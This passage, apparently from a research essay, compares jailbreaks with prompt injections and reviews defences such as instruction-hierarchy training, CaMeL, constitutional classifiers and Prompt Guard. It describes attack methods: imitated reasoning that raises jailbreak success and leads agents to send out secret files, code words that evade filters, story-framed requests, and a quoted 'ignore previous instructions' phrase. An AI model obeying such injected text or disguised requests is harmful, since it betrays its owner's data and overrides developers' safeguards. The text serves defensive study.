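Injections raise the different question of whether the model tracks where each part of its input came from. Role tags are meant to ensure that it does, and Ye and colleagues built probes to test whether they work.

Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages of web text that weren't conversations. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might have learned to detect the styles in which users ask questions and models reason, instead of the tags. The researchers put a copy of each passage inside each of five kinds of tag: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool. The five copies contained the same words, so the probe could tell them apart only by how the tags had changed the hidden states. They added filler text so that the probe couldn't identify the tag from the passage's position.

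They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b wrote its reasoning before each answer. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to "reasoning" for that reasoning.

| Tags around the text | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around the whole conversation | 85% |

The probe gave "user" a probability of only 2% for reasoning-style text inside user tags. Its training could not have taught it what reasoning sounds like, so the style alone must have moved the hidden states in the same direction as a reasoning tag. On four models, users' messages inside tool tags still registered as 76–88% user and at most 20% tool.

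Ye and colleagues go too far in concluding that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the hidden states. A probe measures only certain directions, and tags and style could both move a state along those directions while affecting others differently. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a related boundary in *Readable Before Actionable*. They gave models user messages that either told the model to do a calculation or asked it to summarize a note containing the same command. Their probe scored a randomly chosen instruction higher than a randomly chosen note about 92% of the time, even when quotation marks were a misleading cue. The user's wording marked this boundary, not role tags, but the models did represent the difference between a command to follow and one that was only part of a text to summarize.

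### What role confusion does to behaviour

A model normally acts on its own reasoning, so text that it mistakes for its reasoning should have unusual influence. Ye and colleagues tested this with text that imitated the model's reasoning. Adding this text to harmful requests in a user's message raised success rates from 0–4% to 17–52% on three GPT-5 models and to above 80% on three other OpenAI models. When they put the text in a web page that an agent had to summarise, the agent tried to send out a secret file in 56–70% of attacks. Without the imitation, the rate was 0–2% on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b.

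The imitation seems to have worked because of its style more than the persuasiveness of its argument. Absurd arguments succeeded about as often as plausible ones, at 60% and 63%. When Ye and colleagues had another model reword each imitation to remove the style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the average probability the probe assigned to "reasoning" fell from 79% to 29%. Across the 626 original and reworded attempts on that model, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest probe readings to 90% in the group with the highest.

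In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues tested ordinary injections, with no imitated reasoning. They hid the same command in web pages but varied the text around it, which sometimes claimed that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 trials, the success rate rose from 2% where the model registered the command least strongly as user text to 70% where it did so most strongly.

Falsely presenting an attack as the user's words might make it more likely to succeed, regardless of the effect on the hidden states. Ye and colleagues therefore controlled for the role stated in the surrounding text and found that the probe still predicted success. When its reading was ten percentage points higher, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high.

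The probes are also relevant to attempts to override a system prompt. On gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the sequence registered as system text even without a system tag, while a real system prompt placed 100 tokens into the sequence had a system reading of only 5%. In 160 tests where a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt's, the balance between the system and user readings helped predict which instruction the model would follow, more accurately than prompt length did but far from perfectly.

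### How many jailbreaks does this explain?

The experiments with imitated reasoning are good evidence that one weakness can enable both attacks. Nearly the same text worked as a jailbreak in a user's message and as an injection in a web page, and the probe classified it as reasoning both times. But Ye and colleagues designed the text to exploit role confusion, so its success doesn't show how many other jailbreaks exploit it too. They say that chat jailbreaking is broader than the jailbreaks they studied, which all imitate a more trusted role.

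A user's claim to be a chef with forty guests waiting for pancakes may be false, but it comes from the user and reads like something a user would write. Users are also allowed to give reasons for their requests. A model that identified the speaker perfectly could still give too much weight to the waiting guests. It would be different if the user pretended to be the developer, because the model could then be wrong about who is speaking.

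A request in Zulu needn't involve role confusion either. The model can correctly treat it as the user's text and still comply because of mismatched generalisation. Unfamiliar text may also make the model worse at identifying who is speaking, but these experiments didn't test that.

Prompts filled with examples of compliance are a more promising case for a shared cause, because they imitate the model's earlier replies. Ye and colleagues found that imitated reasoning registered more strongly as the text went on. They suggest, but didn't test, that a similar build-up might explain why very long jailbreaks work. But when a developer's interface lets someone write the opening of a reply, that text really is in the model's turn, so the model isn't mistaken about the role even if it goes on to comply.

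### From a probe to a cause

Removing the style from imitated reasoning was a controlled change, so it shows that style affects whether the attack succeeds. It doesn't show that the effect depends on the signal the probe measures, because the rewording may have changed other things inside the model. Testing that requires changing the signal directly while keeping the text the same.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) found that steering gpt-oss-20b along the direction that separates user text from tool text changed how often injections succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, steering along that direction didn't change the success rate, but steering along a direction calculated by comparing successful injections with failed ones did. Ye and colleagues' evidence that role confusion predicts injection success came from gpt-oss-20b. Role confusion may therefore help cause injections to succeed in that model,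 but be only a side effect, or have little connection to their success, in another.

Russinovich also found a direction that separated successful attacks from unsuccessful ones very well but did not control the model's behaviour. Steering along it left the success rate almost unchanged, at 29.9% compared with 30.3%.

Injections may have several causes too. Some make an agent use the wrong tool, while others let it use the right tool but change a detail, such as the recipient of a payment. When only a detail changed, Russinovich's probes predicted the outcome barely better than chance while the model was reading the injected text, and succeeded only once it was writing the altered detail. Yu and colleagues similarly found that a direction calculated for one source of injected text worked poorly for others.

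Yu and colleagues tried to find where in the model the role signal affects behaviour. They took a prompt that called for a calculator and replaced the component of its hidden state along the role direction with the corresponding component from a prompt about the weather. At layers 8 to 16 of Qwen 2.5 7B, this never changed the model's choice of tool, although a probe could already detect the role there. At layers 18 to 22, it changed 82–98% of choices. However, both prompts were ordinary user instructions, so a pure role signal should have been similar in both. By those later layers, the direction probably also carries information about the task.

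Evidence from newer models is still correlational. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. An adapted role probe was better at distinguishing successful injections from harmless prompts than at distinguishing failed injections from them. A probe trained to detect whether a prompt contained an injection was better with the failed ones. Detecting an injection and obeying it are evidently different things, so a signal that tracks one may be of little use for the other. The best predictor of whether an injection succeeded was how much the model attended to the user's original instruction, not which role it assigned to the text.

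### An experiment to tell one mechanism from two

A better test would apply the same two changes to both kinds of attack, in the same model and without altering any text. One change would restore the role signal to the level that its real source normally produces. The other would restore the refusal signal to the level it has when a user makes the same request plainly. If jailbreaks and injections work through two mechanisms that sometimes overlap, the results should look like this:

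| Attack | Role signal restored | Refusal signal restored |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets a secret pancake recipe by imitating the model's reasoning | Fails | Fails |
| A user gets the recipe by asking for a kitchen play | Still works | Fails |
| A web page makes an assistant forward its owner's email | Fails | Still works |
| A web page makes an assistant print racist abuse | Fails | Fails |

If role confusion caused all of these attacks, restoring the role signal would stop the kitchen play too. The forwarded email should still work after the second change because there is no refusal signal to restore.

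Kumar and Ahuja's replacements are close to the second change, but were made only for jailbreaks, while Russinovich steered the role signal only for injections. A combined experiment would also need random changes of the same size for comparison, since almost any large change can disrupt an attack by disrupting the model. In Russinovich's tests, two random changes harmed the agent's ordinary work more than the change chosen to stop injections.

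## Defence trials: does protection against one attack stop the other?

If jailbreaks were simply a kind of prompt injection, a defence against injection should stop them too. Some defences check whether a request or reply is harmful, regardless of who wrote it. Others keep the model from treating text in an email or web page as an instruction, regardless of what the text asks for. There is trial evidence on each kind of defence against each attack, but few trials measured the same defence against both.

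### Ranking the sources

The best-known way to separate sources is to train the model to rank them. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), ranking the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above web pages and other tool results.

A model that ignored everything below the system prompt would be useless, so the training had to include lower-ranked instructions that the model should follow. The researchers took requests such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split them into parts and put the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if a single message had asked for everything. Where instructions conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction on a web page as a conflict, and used another model, rewarded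 for successful attacks, to plant commands in search results. If M is the model's reply, the aim was

M(request, page + planted command) = M(request, page)

The trained model resisted injections much better than a version trained without these examples. Its resistance to jailbreaks was also more than 30% higher, although Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training. They concluded that the model had internalised the ranking, which would suggest that the two attacks exploit the same weakness.

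The model did become more resistant to jailbreaks, but the ranking probably didn't cause most of the improvement. The researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message, the highest rank, so learning to rank sources would not by itself have made the model refuse them. In some of the training examples, a user told the model it was now DAN, the persona from many early jailbreaks, and the response was a refusal. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. It may have learned to refuse requests written in a certain style, wherever they appear.

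### When the rule is in the system prompt

OpenAI's later version of this training gives clearer evidence. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets of replies. Let A₀ be all possible replies, and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from system to developer, user and tool. Then

Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common, and Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ if they don't

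The model should choose a reply from the last set. Suppose the supermarket's assistant may talk only about food. If a customer asks for a soup recipe in Spanish, some replies satisfy both the supermarket and the customer, so the assistant should give one of them. If the customer asks for a limerick about football, no reply satisfies both, so the assistant should disregard the customer's instruction.

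If the pancake model has no system prompt and a user asks for the kitchen play, nothing ranks above the user, so A₀ still contains every possible reply, and plays that include the recipe satisfy the request. A model that followed the ranking perfectly would write such a play. Its refusal training might stop it, but the formula doesn't include that training. If the developer also bans pancake recipes in the system prompt, a model that follows the ranking would withhold the recipe. Training on the ranking should therefore help against jailbreaks mainly when someone has written the rule down.

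Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini in roughly this situation. They trained it on simple conflicts, such as a system message that forbids a certain word and a user who tries to get the model to say it. An attacker model with no safety training wrote the user's messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5 mini and revised them. A short program checked whether the reply had broken the rule. The team left out jailbreaks because no such program could judge them objectively.

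The researchers then put safety rules in the system prompt and tested the model on difficult conversations about prohibited subjects. The training reduced unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7%. On an internal test of commands hidden in material that agents read, the model's score rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes such commands, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

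The model's helpfulness on the same conversations hardly fell, so it wasn't just refusing more often. Some training tasks had harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model lost credit for refusing them. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, but helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

This is the best trial of one defence against both problems, and it shows that some protection carries over. However, the safety conversations resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, and nobody had optimised them to defeat this model. The system prompt also contained rules, so a user who got around one may have been overriding a trusted instruction, which would make the jailbreak an injection even under the trust-boundary definition. Developers can still make use of the carry-over. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests how well models withstand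 attacks, recommends training models so that a user's instructions can't switch off their safety behaviour.

### Keeping data out of the instructions

Other defences try to give language models something like a database's separation of commands and data. With *StruQ* (2024), an application supplies its instructions and data separately. Software in front of the model marks which is which, and the model is trained to follow only the part marked as instructions. *SecAlign* (2024) also trains the model on pairs of replies to an input with a planted command. One reply does the original task and the other obeys the command, and the training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second.

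StruQ and SecAlign both worked well against injections written by people, but attacks found by automatic search were harder to stop. In SecAlign's tests, these attacks succeeded against two undefended models 89% and 97% of the time. StruQ remained vulnerable to them, while SecAlign cut their success rate to less than a quarter of StruQ's. But *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested both defences on a wider range of tasks and found them less effective than their developers had reported.

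CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses separate models for the user's request and untrusted material, rather than relying on a model to learn the difference. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that reads the request and plans the work as a Python program, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted material but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every action.

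Suppose the owner of an assistant asks it to find a flight number in an email from Ana and send it to Ben. The privileged model writes a program with three steps: fetch Ana's email, have the quarantined model find the flight number, and send the result to Ben. The email also contains a request for the latest sales figures. This request may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return text and can't add a step that looks up the figures. In a different task, the program might have to take the recipient's address from the email. The software would then have a record that the address came from an untrusted source, and the policy could block the message or require the owner's approval.

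CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, and the agents did their ordinary work about as well as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to groups of agents that exchange messages, predicts that any remaining loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at programming.

None of these defences stops an authorised user's request for the kitchen play, because it arrives as a legitimate instruction. CaMeL treats the user as trusted, so its privileged model plans from the user's request, and there may be no untrusted material to control. If someone uses such an agent to run a scam, every step of the program can have a legitimate source. The privileged model might refuse, but that would be because of its refusal training, not CaMeL.

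CaMeL also wouldn't necessarily stop the web page that makes an assistant print racist abuse. If the user has asked for a summary of the page, the quarantined model has to write it, and a command planted in the page could make that model write abuse instead. No tool is misused and the text goes where the user wanted it, so something would still have to check what the text says.

### Judging the content

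*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks, which uses one filter to check the model's input and another to check its output. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of harmful and acceptable kinds of content, and uses it to generate many examples of both. It then trains the filters on these examples to tell harmful content from acceptable content. If a new danger comes up, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

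The output filter checks the reply as the model writes it, so it can catch a prohibited answer whether the user got it with gibberish, a story or hundreds of invented exchanges. The input filter can catch attempts to get around the output filter.

But a reply can look harmless by itself. A user might tell the pancake model to call flour "sand" and milk "rain", and the recipe would then seem to be about sand and rain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) introduced a filter that checks the reply together with the rest of the conversation, which shows what the code words mean.

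Running a filter like this on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so a first filter that needs less compute screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Suppose the first filter uses 1% as much compute as the second and passes on 2% of conversations. The average compute is then 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, or 3% of what running the second filter every time would take. Perez and Sharma also use linear probes, which need little compute because they read hidden states that the model computes anyway. Their complete system uses a fortieth of the compute that their conversation filter used by itself.

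Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to make the system answer eight prohibited questions. None found a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that gets answers to all eight in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. On the company's real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of requests. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so it refused harmless requests even less often.

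These results are impressive, but the test covered only universal jailbreaks, so an attack that got seven full answers would not have counted. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, testers had found no universal jailbreak, but the model's filters had missed one narrow technique.

As Willison warned, a filter of this kind would also have trouble catching the email that asks for sales figures, because nothing in it is prohibited. A better filter might check whether the owner had asked for anything to be sent, but it would then have to separate the owner's text from text from other sources.

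### A filter with labels for both

The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, a small filter that developers can download, was unusual because it was designed to distinguish the two attacks, labelling text as benign, injection or jailbreak. Meta's *Model Card* defined injections as inputs that exploit the way untrusted data is joined to a model's other input, and jailbreaks as malicious instructions meant to override the safety and security features built into a model. This distinction is close to Willison's.

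The examples in Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* fit the definitions less well. The one labelled as an injection is a polite request to recommend one product over all others. Like the email about sales figures, it is an attack only if it comes from the wrong source. The one labelled as a jailbreak is a command to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt, which Willison would call a prompt injection. In these two examples, the labels mainly separate open attempts to take control from subtle ones.

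Meta's Prompt Guard 2 no longer distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections and uses only the labels "benign" and "malicious". Meta describes dropping the injection label as a simplification. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a text is labelled malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. The sample code on the same page stores an attack as "injected text" and then calculates its "jailbreak score".

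The change makes some sense for a filter that has no information about who wrote a text, but it means that Prompt Guard 2 isn't designed to catch the kitchen play or a polite email asking for sales figures, because neither contains an instruction to ignore anything. The filter targets a style of attack that people use for both jailbreaks and injections.

Groq, a company that hosts the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, reports that the model detects 97.5% of attacks in a test where it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. How useful this is depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages are attacks. The filter would catch about 98 of them and also flag about 999 harmless messages, so about one in eleven flagged messages would be an attack. Groq also reports that the filter prevents 81.2% of attacks with little loss of usefulness.

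### The four combinations

The table puts the main results together. The numbers come from different tests, so they show only where each remedy has some effect.

| Attack | Judging content | Separating sources |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by the user | Perez and Sharma: no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing | Guo and colleagues: unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7% with the rules in the system prompt. CaMeL: may have no untrusted text to control |
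| Injection through an email or web page | Prompt Guard 2: looks for open attempts to override instructions, so a polite request may pass | Guo and colleagues: score rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on an internal test. CaMeL: stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo |

If jailbreaks were just prompt injections, the two results in the right-hand column should be similar. They are somewhat similar for a trained ranking, which can protect a written safety rule as well as any other instruction. They differ for CaMeL, which is the purest case of separating sources because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. CaMeL gives strong protection against instructions from someone with no authority to give them, but it is largely irrelevant when an authorised user asks for something the model should refuse.

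The evidence is weakest for the bottom-left combination. Nobody seems to have tested a filter like Anthropic's on a large set of injections that are harmless in both wording and content. A fair test would have to present the same sentences sometimes as the owner's requests and sometimes as a stranger's.

### Training on attacks

Work on image classifiers offers a possible remedy for both attacks. In adversarial training, a program attacks the classifier while it is learning, and the classifier learns from the altered images. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, as a search for the weights w that minimise

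the average over training images of max loss(f(x + δ; w), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label for an image x, and the maximum is the worst damage an attacker can do by changing x within the limit ε. Training reduces the damage from the strongest attack the program can find.

Guo and colleagues' attacker, which kept revising its messages as GPT-5 mini improved, plays much the same role with text. Its changes can be any size, but it can write only in certain places because the higher-ranked instructions stay fixed. Those instructions also determine which replies are correct, so injection is closer in structure to the image problem than jailbreaking is. SecAlign's developers suggested that language models might be easier to secure against injection than classifiers are against adversarial examples, though the later re-test makes this look optimistic.

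A jailbreak needs a different correct answer. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes it from the plain request, which the model refuses. The researchers paired 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests and trained the model so that

M(jailbreak) = M(plain request)

This resembles the equation for injections, but the model has to treat the attacker's text differently. It should answer as if an injected command weren't there, whereas resisting a jailbreak means working out what the user is really asking for and answering that. A model could therefore become very good at ignoring injected commands without getting any better at recognizing a request disguised as a story.

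OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injection. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests. So even within prompt injection, resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to resistance to another.

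GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released to paying ChatGPT users in October 2026, did better still. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports scores of 99.99% for following the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% for resisting indirect injection. The model also resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attacker had. This improvement can't be credited to the injection training, because OpenAI also updated its training data on cyberattacks, biological threats and violence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection under separate headings, which makes sense if a gain on one doesn't guarantee a gain on the other.

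*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be little more than thousands of versions of one attack, so its size is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it.

A fixed set of attacks is a poor test of a finished defence, since real attackers change their approach when one fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues found that they could get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections by adapting their attacks to the particular defence.

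Guo and colleagues ran adaptive tests on their model. They recruited 127 people to make it break rules such as keeping a PIN secret, usually for a share of a $510 bounty if they succeeded. The attackers' success rate fell from 36.2% on the original GPT-5 mini to 11.7% on the trained version, even though they made an average of 52 attempts per task on the trained version and 33 on the original. The rate fell further, to 7.1%, when a second copy of the model checked the replies. But when the team trained an attacker model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. The perfect score on the internal injection test was for attacks written in advance, so it doesn't mean that the model was immune.

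### Removing what a jailbreak could release

A developer can also try to make a successful jailbreak less useful. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This suits a downloadable model, because users can switch off any filter, and researchers have shown how to remove a model's tendency to refuse. Neither step gives users knowledge that the model never learned, though they could train the model themselves or put the missing information in the prompt.

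On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. One reason may be that K3.1 Pro was built from K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more of the later stage of training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 already knew. Skill at exploiting flaws also overlaps with general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

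Removing an ability from the model this way applies whether an attacker uses a jailbreak, an injection or altered weights. It does little to prevent racist abuse, which takes no special knowledge to write. It does nothing to stop a stranger from getting the assistant to email them the sales figures, because the assistant only needs to know how to send an email.
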